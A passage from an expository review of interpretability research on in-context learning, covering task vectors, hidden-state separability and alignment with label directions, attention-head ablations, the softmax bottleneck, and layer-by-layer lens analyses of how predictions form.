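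### Beyond letters and lists

The ten tasks in this study have one-token answers, and most follow a rule that a short phrase could describe. Hendel and colleagues had already warned that a single vector might not be enough for harder tasks such as arithmetic reasoning, and later experiments confirm this.

Li and colleagues tested 14 simple tasks in Gemma 3 models of 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. On 12 of them, task vectors improved with more demonstrations, roughly tracking the model's own accuracy. The two exceptions were counting the colours and counting the fruits in a list of three words. The models solved these tasks much better with 32 demonstrations than with fewer, but the task vectors recovered less than half of that accuracy.

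Of the prompt's fixed tokens, such as "Q", the line break and the colon, mostly only the colon right before an answer yielded a vector that could transfer the task. A linear probe could identify the task from the hidden states at nearly every position, so probing alone would have missed this difference. The model therefore represents the task almost throughout the prompt, but forms a vector that can drive the answer mostly where it needs to give one.

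Even for simple tasks, the state at the last arrow may not contain all the task information. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that inserting task vectors at every arrow in a prompt with demonstrations gave consistently better accuracy in Llama-13B and Pythia-12B than inserting one at the last arrow alone.

Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, compared several condensed forms on a wider range of tasks. These are their results for Llama-3.1-8B, in percent:

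| Task | Query only | Task vector | Function vector | Task operator | Eight demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uppercase | 0.0 | 88.3 | 50.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Translation | 1.6 | 53.1 | 64.1 | 71.9 | 71.1 |
| Reversing a list | 0.0 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 51.6 | 48.4 |
| Removing duplicates | 0.0 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 28.1 | 37.5 |
| School mathematics | 37.9 | 41.3 | 41.7 | 75.8 | 80.1 |

Single vectors do well at converting text to uppercase and recover much of the accuracy on translation, but they mostly fail at reversing lists and removing duplicates. In Qwen3-8B, however, a function vector reached 57.0 percent accuracy on removing duplicates, compared with 76.6 percent for demonstrations.

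The task operator in the table rests on an exact identity. Let $u$ be the output of an attention head at some position of the query, and $u'$ the output it would have if it could not attend to the demonstrations. If a share $w$ of its attention stays outside the demonstrations, then

$$u = w\,u' + b,$$

where $b$ is what the head takes from the demonstrations. A head that gives them 75 percent of its attention has $w = 0.25$. The demonstrations then add a vector and also reduce what the head takes from the query to a quarter. Xiong and colleagues averaged $w$ and $b$ over 32 prompts and applied the averages to new queries without demonstrations. The effect on each query depends on $u'$, and so on the query itself, which a fixed vector cannot achieve in the same way.

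This operator is a much less compact summary than a task vector. It has values for every head in every layer, and acts on the fixed tokens around the query, the words of the query, and the generated tokens. For some tasks, it needs to act on all three. In Qwen3-4B, an operator that acted only on the fixed tokens scored 100 percent on the uppercase task but 7.8 percent on reversing lists. Including the generated tokens raised the list-reversal score to 8.6 percent, including the words of the query instead raised it to 18.0 percent, and including both raised it to 39.1 percent, close to the 43.8 percent that the model reached with demonstrations.

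When Xiong and colleagues kept only the added part $b$, and only at the fixed tokens, accuracy fell to zero on every lexical and list task and even on uppercase. They conclude that scaling is essential, but function vectors are also purely additive and scored 94.5 percent on uppercase in the same model. The result applies to Xiong and colleagues' way of adding vectors at many layers and positions, and does not show that addition fails in general.

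The strong sufficiency claim is nearly true for a task like uppercase, since one vector at the last position can replace the demonstrations almost entirely. For reversing a list, the demonstrations also affect how the model reads each item and how it continues after each word it writes. Jiang and colleagues did not measure TDNV on such tasks. A U-shaped curve on them would show that the task can be identified from the last position at some depth, but the model could still depend on what the demonstrations had changed at other positions.

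## From hidden state to label distribution

Once a model has computed the answer, it still has to express it as probabilities over tokens. For two labels A and B, such as "positive" and "negative", this step depends on a single direction. If $E_A$ and $E_B$ are the labels' rows in the unembedding matrix and $h$ is the normalised final state at the last position, the softmax gives

$$\ln\frac{p(A)}{p(B)} = (E_A-E_B)\cdot h.$$

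The model therefore gives A a higher probability than B if $h$ points towards $E_A-E_B$, and a lower one if it points away. Components of $h$ perpendicular to $E_A-E_B$ don't affect this comparison, even if they encode the reviewer's verdict perfectly.

### Separability and alignment

Suppose hidden states have only two dimensions and the vocabulary consists of two labels, A and B, with vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0). All queries of class A produce the state (0.2, 1), and all queries of class B produce (0.2, −1).

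| State | Logit of A | Logit of B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A: (0.2, 1) | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.60 |
| Class B: (0.2, −1) | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.60 |
| Class A after a clockwise quarter turn: (1, −0.2) | 1 | −1 | 0.88 |
| Class B after a clockwise quarter turn: (−1, −0.2) | −1 | 1 | 0.12 |

The second coordinate separates the original states perfectly, but the unembedding uses only the first, so the model labels everything A. After the quarter turn, the model labels both classes correctly, giving the correct label a probability of 0.88 in each case. If both classes are equally common, accuracy rises from 50 to 100 percent, even though the turn adds no information.

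In *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry*, Haolin Yang and colleagues (a different group from the one that studied emotions) call the two properties at work here separability and alignment. For a direction $u$ of length one, separability is the share of the $n$ states that fall on the correct side of a boundary perpendicular to $u$:

$$S(u)=\frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_{i\in A}\mathbb{1}[u\cdot h_i\ge 0]+\sum_{i\in B}\mathbb{1}[u\cdot h_i<0]\right).$$

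The maximum separability $S^*$ is the highest separability along any direction. In the example, $S^*$ is 1, along (0, 1), while the separability along the direction of the label difference, (1, 0), is only 0.5.

Their theorem says that accuracy cannot exceed $S^*$. To answer A correctly, a model must give A at least as high a score as B, so the state must lie on A's side along the label difference. The same holds for B. Every correct answer therefore also counts towards the separability in that direction, and

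$$\text{accuracy}\;\le\; S\left(\frac{E_A-E_B}{\lVert E_A-E_B\rVert}\right)\;\le\; S^*.$$

Accuracy equals $S^*$ when no other token outscores both labels, which the paper calls output alignment, and the best separating direction matches the label difference, which it calls directional alignment. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, because a slightly tilted direction may separate the same states equally well. With more than two labels, a weighted average of separability over all label pairs replaces $S^*$.

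The theorem's two conditions are useful, but its bound is often uninformative. The experiments used at most 1,000 test queries per dataset, and a hidden state of Llama2-70B has 8,192 numbers. If 1,000 such vectors are linearly independent, some direction separates them perfectly for any labels, even random ones, so $S^*$ is 1. Haolin Yang and colleagues instead trained a linear classifier on half of the states and measured its accuracy on the other half. This score is more informative because the direction has to work for new queries.

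### Demonstrations mainly improve alignment

They applied these measures to seven Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. In three of the six datasets, the task is to identify a property of a text, such as the sentiment of a film review. In the other three, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The prompts contained either eight demonstrations or none.

With demonstrations, separability rose quickly in the early layers of Llama2-70B and then levelled off. Alignment rose sharply only after that. One measure of alignment is the share of the states' variance that lies along the label difference. The quarter turn in the example would raise this share from 0 to 100 percent. The number of directions in which the states vary substantially first grew, then shrank as alignment improved. Without demonstrations, this number kept growing, and alignment improved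 much less.

Separability was almost the same with and without demonstrations, although accuracy differed by about 80 percentage points. Separability also barely changed when the number of demonstrations rose from 4 to 24, or when the demonstrations were chosen to resemble the query, but alignment improved in both cases. So the models separate favourable from unfavourable reviews even when nothing in the prompt shows which labels to use.

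Llama3-8B answered 76.2 percent of queries correctly with demonstrations and 0.3 percent without. On a task with two equally common labels, a model that always answered "positive" would score about 50 percent, so a score near zero means that the model usually outputs something that isn't a label. This can happen because Haolin Yang and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it ranked first in the whole vocabulary. If the correct label is "positive" and a model gives it a probability of 3 percent, "negative" 1 percent and a line break 10 percent, the answer counts as wrong even though the correct label is three times as probable as the other. Much of the accuracy gap therefore reflects output alignment, and comparing only the labels would probably show a smaller gap.

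### Previous-token heads and induction heads

Two kinds of attention head contribute to these changes. A previous-token head attends from each position to the token just before it. An induction head attends to tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token. In the film prompt, a previous-token head at the first "positive" attends to the colon before it and adds information from that colon to the label's state. An induction head at the final colon then attends to "positive" and "negative", because both followed a colon, and copies information from them. This resembles the label slots in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*.

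Haolin Yang and colleagues ranked all heads by how strongly they showed each attention pattern and set the outputs of the top 10 percent to zero:

| Heads removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 80.57 percent |
| Random heads | 79.13 percent |
| Previous-token heads | 33.11 percent |
| Induction heads | 2.50 percent |

Removing the previous-token heads made the classes much less separable, whereas removing the induction heads left separability largely intact but severely reduced alignment. At 2.5 percent accuracy, the model has mostly stopped producing labels, as it does without demonstrations, rather than confusing positive and negative reviews.

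The researchers identified induction heads by how strongly they attend from the final colon to the labels in the demonstrations, so removing these heads cuts off much of the model's direct access to those labels. The ablation is strong evidence that this access matters, but weaker evidence about whether the heads simply copy the labels or use them in a more complicated way.

When the prompt had no demonstrations, removing the induction heads had almost no effect, since there were no labels to read. Removing the previous-token heads still reduced separability, so these heads do more than prepare the demonstrations for induction heads. They may help combine neighbouring words into phrases, which a model needs for almost any text.

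The relative importance of the two kinds of head also changes if the right label never appears in the prompt. The researchers tested this by asking for the professions of famous people, using only demonstrations with other professions. The induction heads still improved alignment, but removing the previous-token heads now lowered accuracy more than removing the induction heads did. Including the right label among the demonstrations raised accuracy substantially.

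### Labels without meaning

In another experiment, Haolin Yang and colleagues replaced the labels with symbols, using "@" for negative film reviews and "#" for positive ones. The symbols have no inherent connection to sentiment, so the model had to infer their meaning from the demonstrations. Accuracy was lower than with ordinary labels, and alignment rose later and less.

To see what the states represented, the researchers used the unembedding to decode the states' main directions of variation. In Llama2-70B, which has 80 layers, "positive" appeared among the top tokens at layer 25 and "negative" at layer 26, even though neither word was a label in the demonstrations. "@" first appeared at layer 41 and "#" at layer 42. The words and symbols then competed until the final layers, which probably explains some of the errors.

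The model represents the sentiment in ordinary words about 16 layers before it represents the label the prompt requires, which supports the conversion claim. With ordinary labels, the two steps are hard to tell apart because the word for the sentiment is also the answer.

### Narrowing the vocabulary to the labels

Output alignment requires the labels to outscore the rest of the vocabulary. In *Context-Gated Associative Retrieval*, Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026) tracked this in Llama-3-8B by applying the logit lens at every layer and estimating how many tokens the resulting distribution effectively covered. For film reviews, the distribution stayed broad without demonstrations but collapsed onto the label set in the later layers when demonstrations were included. The results were similar for news topics and question types.

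They then tested how much of the benefit of demonstrations a fixed vector can provide. They subtracted each query's state without demonstrations, $q_i$, from its state with demonstrations, and averaged the differences over many queries to get a context vector $\bar c$. The score of token $v$ is then

$$r_v = E_v\cdot q_i+\lambda\,E_v\cdot\bar c,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the context. On film reviews, this reached up to about 86 percent accuracy, compared with about 95 percent for the full prompt.

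Since $\bar c$ is the same for every query, the second term adds a fixed amount to each token's score. This can raise both labels above all other tokens and correct a general preference for one of them, but it can't separate favourable reviews from hostile ones. Fixed amounts would not help in the two-dimensional example, because label A leads by 0.4 for both classes. The sum works on 86 percent of the reviews, so the states without demonstrations must already differ along the label difference in most cases. Demonstrations therefore seem to turn the states less on this task than the example suggests, and to raise the labels' scores more. The 86 percent is the best result across many combinations of layers and strengths, so it is somewhat inflated.

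A model can also narrow the candidates by removing information. *Mechanism of Task-oriented Information Removal in In-context Learning* reports that, without demonstrations, the state of a query contains information for many possible tasks, which leads to arbitrary outputs. Filtering selected information out of this state steers the model towards the intended task, and demonstrations have a similar effect. The study also identified "denoising heads" that contribute to the removal. Blocking them lowered accuracy significantly, especially when the model could not copy the correct label because it was absent from the demonstrations.

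The two descriptions are compatible. If a line break has a logit of 3 and the labels have 2 and 1, a model can output the higher-scoring label by either adding 2 to both labels or subtracting 2 from the line break. Haolin Yang and colleagues showed that removal can help. When they kept only the ten strongest directions of variation across a set of queries, accuracy under the logit lens rose by more than 10 percent in some layers, mainly those just after alignment began to improve.

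### Answers that the output misses

If a model's states are separable but poorly aligned, a new classifier should be able to extract better answers from them. Chételat, Cotnareanu and colleagues (2025), in *InnerThoughts*, tested this on Llama3 70B with multiple-choice questions and no demonstrations. They trained a small neural network to predict the correct option from the last position's states at all 80 layers, without changing the model itself. For comparison, they trained other predictors on the logits of the answer options or on the last layer's state alone. The following table gives the accuracy in percent:

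| Questions | Model's own answer | Linear classifier on logits | Network on last state | Network on all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra (AQuA) | 36.5 | 36.9 | 43.5 | 47.2 |
| Continuing a passage (HellaSwag) | 82.2 | 83.6 | 85.1 | 87.2 |
| Logical reasoning (LogiQA) | 64.3 | 64.5 | 65.0 | 66.6 |
| Reading comprehension (CosmosQA) | 78.4 | 79.7 | 79.9 | 80.3 |
| Medicine (MedMCQA) | 83.6 | 83.8 | 83.9 | 84.0 |
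| General knowledge (MMLU) | 73.9 | 73.8 | 73.7 | 74.1 |

On the algebra questions, correcting the logits hardly helped, but using the last state alone yielded about two thirds of the total gain. A linear classifier on that state did as well (44.1 percent). The final state therefore contained information about the correct option along directions that the label vectors don't use. This is an example of poor directional alignment in a real model. On the general knowledge and medicine questions, there was almost nothing to gain.

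The algebra predictor, like any probe trained on correct answers, may have learned things that Llama3 70B has not, especially since it was trained on about 68,000 questions.

Using all layers together gave the best result on every dataset. Chételat and colleagues offer several reasons why earlier states could add something to the last one. The information in the last state may be arranged in a way that suits next-token prediction but not this task, and some layers may specialise in certain abilities. They also point out that 80 layers with 64 attention heads each, and 128 dimensions per head, would need 655,360 dimensions to keep all contributions apart. The state has only 8,192, so the contributions must overlap. An injective model still loses no information, but the overlap can make a contribution harder for a small network to extract.

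### What the output can express

Even with perfectly aligned labels, the output cannot take every possible form. Llama-3.1-8B produces about 128,000 logits from a state of 4,096 numbers, so its logits can vary in at most 4,096 independent directions. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) worked out what this implies. Let $A$ be the matrix of true log-probabilities, with one row per context and one column per token. The model's logits form the product $HW_U^\top$, where $H$ holds one final state per context, and the rank of this product is at most the width $d$ of the states. The softmax ignores any constant added to all logits of a context, which can change the rank by at most one. So if

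$$d<\mathrm{rank}(A)-1,$$

the model gets the distribution wrong for at least one context, no matter how powerful its layers are.

With one-dimensional states and three tokens whose vectors are 1, 0 and −1, the logits are $h$, 0 and $-h$, so the middle token can never have the highest logit on its own. Two dimensions remove this problem, because we can place the vectors of all $V$ tokens evenly around a circle and choose a state that points towards the desired token. As the state gets longer, the token's probability rises from $1/V$ towards 1. Godey and Artzi (2026) prove in *Lost in Backpropagation* that two dimensions are enough to give the most likely token its correct probability for a vocabulary of any size.

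A label distribution also needs correct probabilities for labels other than the most likely one. Basri and Jacobs (2026), in *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, show that even a random output matrix can give accurate probabilities for a fairly large number of top tokens. The softmax bottleneck is therefore unlikely to prevent a model from giving "positive" and "negative" the right probabilities. Any errors it causes should fall mainly on unlikely tokens.

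Godey and Artzi argue that the bottleneck does more harm during training. The loss specifies a desired change for every logit, but the unembedding matrix reduces this signal to $d$ numbers before it reaches the layers. In five model families, the lost part had 95 to 99 percent of the length of the full signal. The lost and surviving parts are perpendicular, so by Pythagoras the surviving part had 14 to 31 percent of the length, not 1 to 5 percent. A random subspace would keep a similar share, about $\sqrt{4096/128000}\approx 18$ percent for a model with the dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B.

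To show that this can prevent learning, they trained a transformer of width 576 on an artificial language in which every text repeats a single random token. An accurate solution exists for any vocabulary size, but learning became harder as the vocabulary grew, and with 131,072 tokens no learning rate they tried worked properly. This suggests that a model can fail to find well-aligned states even where they exist. Part of the difficulty may come from having fewer examples per token. The amount of training text stayed the same, so each token appeared about 40,000 times in the smallest vocabulary and only about 300 times in the largest.

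### What the top logits reveal about the query

The full set of logits preserves almost everything in the final state. If the columns of the unembedding matrix are linearly independent, the logits determine the normalised state exactly. Most of the loss occurs when we look at only a few tokens. For example, the log-odds of "positive" against "negative" reduce thousands of numbers to one.

Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, measured how much of a query remains visible at each stage. They showed three vision-language models computer-generated images of three to ten simple objects and asked questions such as "Is there a blue sphere in the image?", to be answered in one word. Small neural networks then tried to predict properties of the image, either from the hidden states or from some of the final logits. For images that did contain the object, the accuracies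 for Qwen3-VL-8B were as follows, in percent:

| Property | Guessing | Best hidden state | Two top logits | About 35 top logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of the object | 12 | 83 | 16 | 84 |
| Shape of the object | 33 | 100 | 40 | 94 |
| Material of the object | 50 | 83 | 52 | 62 |
| Size of the object | 50 | 89 | 59 | 76 |
| Colours of other objects | 50 | 69 | 50 | 64 |

The top two logits, for "yes" and "no", revealed little about the object and nothing about the colours of the other objects. A few dozen logits revealed much more, including properties that were irrelevant to the question. The high values for shape and colour are partly expected, because the question always named the shape and often the colour. The networks could also predict properties that the question did not mention, but less accurately.

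The output is thus far from an ideal information bottleneck, which would keep only the information needed for the answer. This matters for privacy because users can sometimes see the top logits or estimate them by sampling many answers. In the film prompt, the scores of words other than the two labels might reveal what a review was about.

With several hundred logits, accuracy dropped to chance for most properties. The larger sets include the smaller ones, so they cannot contain less information. The networks probably overfitted, which Fedzechkina and colleagues also consider possible.

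### Accuracy and calibration

The separability theorem covers only which label is most probable, not how probable it is. Tripling the length of the two rotated states in the example leaves the model's answers unchanged but raises their probability from 0.88 to 0.998. Probabilities are calibrated if they match the frequency of correct answers, so that answers with a probability of 0.88 are right 88 percent of the time. In the example, the model is always right, so 0.88 is too low. For a model that was right 90 percent of the time, 0.998 would be badly overconfident.

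Research on prompting often uses "calibration" differently, to mean correcting a model's general preference for certain labels. One method gives the model a prompt with a placeholder such as "[N/A]" in place of the question, records which labels the model favours, and corrects for that preference on real questions. Before the quarter turn, this method could reveal that A's logit is always 0.4 too high. After the correction, both classes would get a probability of 0.50, so the bias would be gone but the model still couldn't distinguish the classes. When Chételat and colleagues tried such a correction on Llama3 70B, accuracy fell slightly on all six datasets.

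Their own predictor brought the largest gains on the datasets where the model's top two options had the closest probabilities, and it widened the gap between them. A wider gap makes an answer more confident but not necessarily better calibrated. On the algebra questions, the predictor was right 47 percent of the time, so it would be overconfident if it gave its chosen options an average probability much above 0.47.

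## How the prediction takes shape from layer to layer

In the film prompt, both "positive" and "negative" have to score higher than the rest of the vocabulary before the unembedding can favour "positive" over "negative". Several studies divide this process into stages. Most of them use lenses, so a proposed stage could reflect a change in the model or only a change in what the lens can decode.

### Deleting and swapping layers

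The best-known set of stages comes from Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*. In models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters, they either deleted one layer, so that the residual stream passed straight to the next, or swapped two neighbouring layers. The altered models kept 72 to 95 percent of their original top-token accuracy without retraining. Deleting the first layer was catastrophic in every model, and changes near the end also did a lot of damage. In the middle, swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one.

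Belrose and colleagues had earlier found that only the first layer was crucial, and that deleting any other layer barely raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error. Lad and colleagues regard the first layer as an extension of the embedding; without this layer, the other layers receive input unlike anything they were trained on.

They combined these results with other measurements and proposed four stages:

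| Stage | Proposed function | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Joins neighbouring tokens into words and names | Attention favours nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Builds features that depend on context | Probes for word meaning do best near the middle, while the logit lens still spreads its probability over many tokens |
| Prediction ensembling | Turns features into scores for next tokens | "Prediction neurons" appear and the logit lens distribution narrows |
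| Residual sharpening | Removes features that favour wrong tokens | "Suppression neurons" outnumber prediction neurons |

A neuron in the feed-forward part adds a fixed vector $w_{\text{out}}$ to the residual stream, scaled by how active the neuron is. Apart from normalisation, the product $W_U w_{\text{out}}$ gives the neuron's effect on every logit. A prediction neuron strongly raises the logits of a few tokens, and a suppression neuron strongly lowers those of a few. Across 16 models, prediction neurons appeared from about the midpoint and suppression neurons predominated near the end. Lad and colleagues also ran some blocks of five layers twice. Repeating blocks from the second half made the final distribution more concentrated, and repeating those at 80 to 90 percent of depth also improved benchmark results.

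The deletion tests alone can't establish these stages. If all 32 layers of a model made the same kind of small correction, deleting any one would also leave most predictions unchanged. Swapping neighbouring layers moves each by only one place, so it can't show whether a feature-building layer would still work after the prediction layers. The sensitivity of the first and last layers does suggest that they are specialised. The boundary in the middle depends on the neuron counts and on the logit lens, which may fail to read the earlier states. Lad and colleagues call the boundaries approximate and say that several stages may share a layer.

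### Frequent words in early readings

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) cut off Wikipedia passages at random points and recorded the tuned lens's top token at every layer of four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. In Pythia-6.9B, the top token was one of the ten most frequent tokens in over 75 percent of readings after the first layer, but in only about a third of final predictions. About 80 percent of the tokens ranked first after the first layer had lost that rank by the final layer, and for rare tokens the share was close to 100 percent.

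They call this pattern "Guess-then-Refine". In their account, the model begins with statistically likely tokens because it has gathered little context, and later layers replace them with tokens that fit the text.

The lens could produce this pattern without any guess by the model. Its training minimises the average divergence from the model's final distribution $p$. If a state contains no usable information about the prompt, the lens has to give the same distribution $q$ every time, and the best choice is the average of the final distributions:

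$$\arg\min_q\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}\right] = \mathbb{E}[p].$$

Suppose a model gives "the" a probability of 0.4 after every prompt, and gives the other 0.6 to "red" after half of the prompts and to "cold" after the rest. A lens that can't distinguish the prompts does best with 0.4 for "the" and 0.3 for each of the other two. "The" is then the top token in every early reading, even though it is never the top token in the final prediction.

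Gupta and colleagues tested whether the lens was responsible by comparing each token's average probability under the tuned lens with its average in the final layer. The two matched closely, whereas the logit lens gave frequent tokens far too little probability in early layers. But in the example with "red" and "cold", the averages match exactly even though the lens has no information about the prompt, so this test can't rule out a fallback on word frequency.

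They also retrained the lens after cutting the weight of "the" in the training loss to a thousandth. "The" was still the second most common top-scoring token in the early layers of Pythia-6.9B. This is better evidence, because a lens that could set every token's score freely would have pushed "the" almost to zero. However, the tuned lens can't set scores that freely, because it has only one matrix and one constant vector per layer, and the unembedding then scores all tokens from the same output. If the unembedding row for "the" is similar to those for other frequent words, training the lens on those words would also raise the score of "the".

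They also argue that a bias in the lens should show up at every layer, since all the lenses share the same training objective. But even with a shared objective, a lens that falls back on frequency would do so less as the states came to hold more information.

The ablations therefore make it less likely that the lens favours "the" because training updates that token so often, but they don't answer the main objection. A useful control would be a lens that has only the constant vector and ignores the state. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the constant already accounted for most of the tuned lens's early advantage over the logit lens. If a constant-only lens produced frequent tokens just as often in Pythia-6.9B, the 75 percent would not be evidence about individual states. Showing that the model itself begins with a guess would require removing the supposed guess from an early state and finding that later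 layers then work differently.

### Collecting the options before choosing one

The same study has stronger evidence about tasks with a fixed set of answers. Gupta and colleagues gave the models four demonstrations of either sentiment classification or multiple-choice questions with the options A to D. Under the tuned lens, the valid answers usually reached the top ranks within the first half of the layers. After that, which of them ranked highest kept changing on the multiple-choice questions. On the sentiment task, Pythia-6.9B favoured "positive" on average until the last layer.

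They then tested this order without a lens. They ran a sentiment prompt, saved the hidden state at the position that produces the answer, and copied it into the same layer of a multiple-choice run. When they patched an early layer, the model still answered with A, B, C or D. When they patched a later layer, it answered the multiple-choice question with "positive" or "negative".

In three of the four models, the switch came at about the layer where the tuned lens first ranked all the valid options above all other tokens. In Llama3-8B, the tuned lens estimate of this point was too late because the top tokens included near-misses such as "neutral" and lower-case letters.

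So from some layer on, the state at the last position determines which set of labels the model uses. A state from an earlier layer doesn't, because the remaining layers can still get the labels from the surrounding prompt. This fits the task-vector experiments, in which a state from an intermediate layer carries a task into a new prompt.

The experiment is weaker evidence that the model chooses later, because Gupta and colleagues counted only which set the output belonged to. They could also have checked whether it matched the answer to the original review. Suppose the sentiment prompt ends in a hostile review. If a state taken just after the switch already makes the patched run answer "negative", the model settled on the verdict at the same time as the options. If such states lead to "positive" whether the review was favourable or hostile, the model represented the options before choosing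 between them.

### The first token of a longer answer

Some factual answers take several tokens, such as "New York City". Gupta and colleagues recorded the first layer at which each token of a correct answer reached the top of the tuned lens. These were the averages for Pythia-6.9B, which has 32 layers:

| Token | Layer |
|---|---|
| Only token of a one-token answer | about 15 |
| First token of a three-token answer | about 27 |
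| Second token of a three-token answer | about 20 |
| Third token of a three-token answer | about 12 |

They suggest that the first token is harder because it sets the direction for the whole answer. Once "New York" is in the text, "City" is an easy continuation that may not require looking up the fact again. For wrong answers, later tokens still tended to appear at earlier layers than the first token, but longer answers did not take more layers than one-token answers, as they had for correct answers. Anticipating several tokens therefore can't be the whole reason for the delay.

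In ordinary text, determiners such as "the" first reached the top around layer 5, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so closer to layer 20. The fallback on frequency is a problem again here, because a lens that shows "the" whenever it lacks information is right very early each time the model goes on to output "the". Gupta and colleagues found the same pattern when they recorded the last time a token entered the top ranks instead of the first. That doesn't remove the problem, because a default token that happens to be right can enter the top ranks early and stay there.

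### The directions that trained lenses read

Lombardo and colleagues studied geometry with lenses trained for eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Their lens replaces a state $h$ with $(I+A_\ell)h+b_\ell$ before applying the unembedding, so $A_\ell$ describes how the lens corrects the state. A singular value decomposition of $A_\ell$ finds the $k$ directions in the state that the lens corrects most strongly. Lombardo and colleagues call the span of these directions the predictive readout subspace and compare it between neighbouring layers.

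To compare two subspaces, take a matrix with perpendicular unit-length columns for each, $Q_\ell$ and $Q_{\ell+1}$. The singular values of $Q_\ell^\top Q_{\ell+1}$ are the cosines of the principal angles $\theta_r$ between the subspaces. The similarity is their mean:

$$\mathrm{RSS}_\ell = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{r=1}^{k}\cos\theta_r.$$

Two planes that share a line and are tilted by 60 degrees have principal angles of 0 and 60 degrees, so their similarity is $(1+0.5)/2 = 0.75$. Identical subspaces score 1 and perpendicular ones score 0. Unrelated subspaces usually score above 0, because the average squared cosine between random $k$-dimensional subspaces of a $d$-dimensional space is $k/d$. When $k$ is 15 percent of the width, their average similarity can be as high as about 0.39, so values are comparable only for the same $k$.

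In all eight models, the similarity rose in the early layers, stayed roughly level for a long stretch, and fell near the end. Lombardo and colleagues interpret this as three phases, in which the model first adds candidates for the next token, then raises one above the others, and finally writes it in a form that the unembedding can decode.

| Phase | Average share of depth | Logit lens ranks final token first | Share of ten extra layers, Qwen2.5 | Share of ten extra layers, OLMo2 |
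|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 19.8 percent | about 1 percent of positions | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| Middle | 59.0 percent | 3 to 10 percent | 8.9 | 6.2 |
| Late | 21.2 percent | 30 to 50 percent | 0.0 | 1.1 |

The trained lens ranked the final token first much earlier. According to the paper's summary, the share of positions where it did so rose from 20 to 35 percent during the early phase, though elsewhere the paper gives 28 to 33 percent after layer 1. The share reached about 56 percent in the middle phase.

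The early figures are close to those of Gupta and colleagues. If about 80 percent of the top-ranked tokens in early layers are later replaced, about 20 percent already match the final prediction. Both studies used lenses trained to predict the final output. One study interprets the early tokens as provisional guesses, and the other as candidates that the model has already placed in its state. The percentage alone is not enough to establish either interpretation.

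The phase boundaries also depend on the method. It splits the similarity curve at the middle of the network, draws a straight line between the ends of each half, and places a boundary where the curve is farthest from that line, so it finds one boundary in each half of almost any smooth, hump-shaped curve. A plain parabola would give phases of 25, 50 and 25 percent, which is within the spread that Lombardo and colleagues report (standard deviations of about 7, 12 and 9 percentage points). The lens could also cause part of the late fall in similarity. Near the output, a lens makes hardly any correction, so its correction matrix is close to zero and the matrix's strongest directions may be mostly noise.

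The finding about extra depth is harder to explain this way, because a stretched parabola would give the middle phase only five of every ten extra layers. But the finding comes from eight models in which depth increases with overall size. Lombardo and colleagues made no interventions and describe their evidence as correlational.

Their measurements of the hidden states don't match a simple sequence of compression and expansion either. The effective rank rose through the early phase and then stayed roughly level, except for a modest dip in the middle phase of the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The middle phase runs from about 20 to 79 percent of depth, close to the range in the mix-compress-refine account, but in that account the states contract during the middle phase.

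### How much of a state affects the output

A lens shows which directions predict the output, but the later layers may respond to different ones. In *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) instead considered, for each layer, all the hidden states from which the rest of the model would still reach a low prediction loss. Around a state that leads to a good prediction, this low-loss region is narrower in directions that affect the output than in directions that don't.

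For a small change $\delta$ to the states at a layer, the divergence between the original and the altered output is approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top K_\ell\,\delta, \qquad K_\ell = J_\ell^\top F J_\ell, \qquad F = \mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top,$$

where $J_\ell$ holds the derivatives of the logits with respect to the states and $p$ is the output distribution. The eigenvectors of $K_\ell$ with large eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ are the sensitive directions, and their effective number is $(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2/\sum_i\lambda_i^2$. Two equal eigenvalues with all others at zero give 2.

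At almost every layer, changes along sensitive directions affected the output by orders of magnitude more than changes of the same length in other directions. The effective number of sensitive directions grew gradually with depth, mostly in the middle and later layers, with no sign of an earlier narrowing. It stayed far below the width of the states, so most of what a state contains has little immediate effect on the next token.

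Like the Jacobian lens, this method detects only the effects of small changes, so it can miss a direction whose effect switches on or off abruptly. Some directions that look irrelevant could therefore still help decide between candidates.

### Later layers and underused depth

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) argue in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* that models make poor use of the second half of their layers. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 70B, usually on ten school mathematics problems. Relative to the length of the residual stream, the size of each layer's update was fairly steady in the first half, dropped sharply around the middle, and grew again only in the last few layers. Some decline is expected because the stream gets longer as layers add to it. The updates also changed direction around the middle. Many earlier layers partly cancelled what was already in the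 stream, while later layers tended to strengthen it.

They also skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the updates of all later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the second half barely changed those updates, but it affected the output about as much as skipping an earlier layer. So the later layers make useful corrections that depend little on one another.

Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer only at earlier positions and measured the effect at later ones. For most layers in the second half, the effect was small, so later positions seem to rely mainly on what earlier positions compute in the first half. The logit lens also began to approach the final distribution around the midpoint. The researchers conclude that the second half refines the current prediction instead of computing results that other steps can use. The conference version of *Do Language Models Use Their Depth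 Efficiently?* adds OLMo 2 to the Llama and Qwen models tested.

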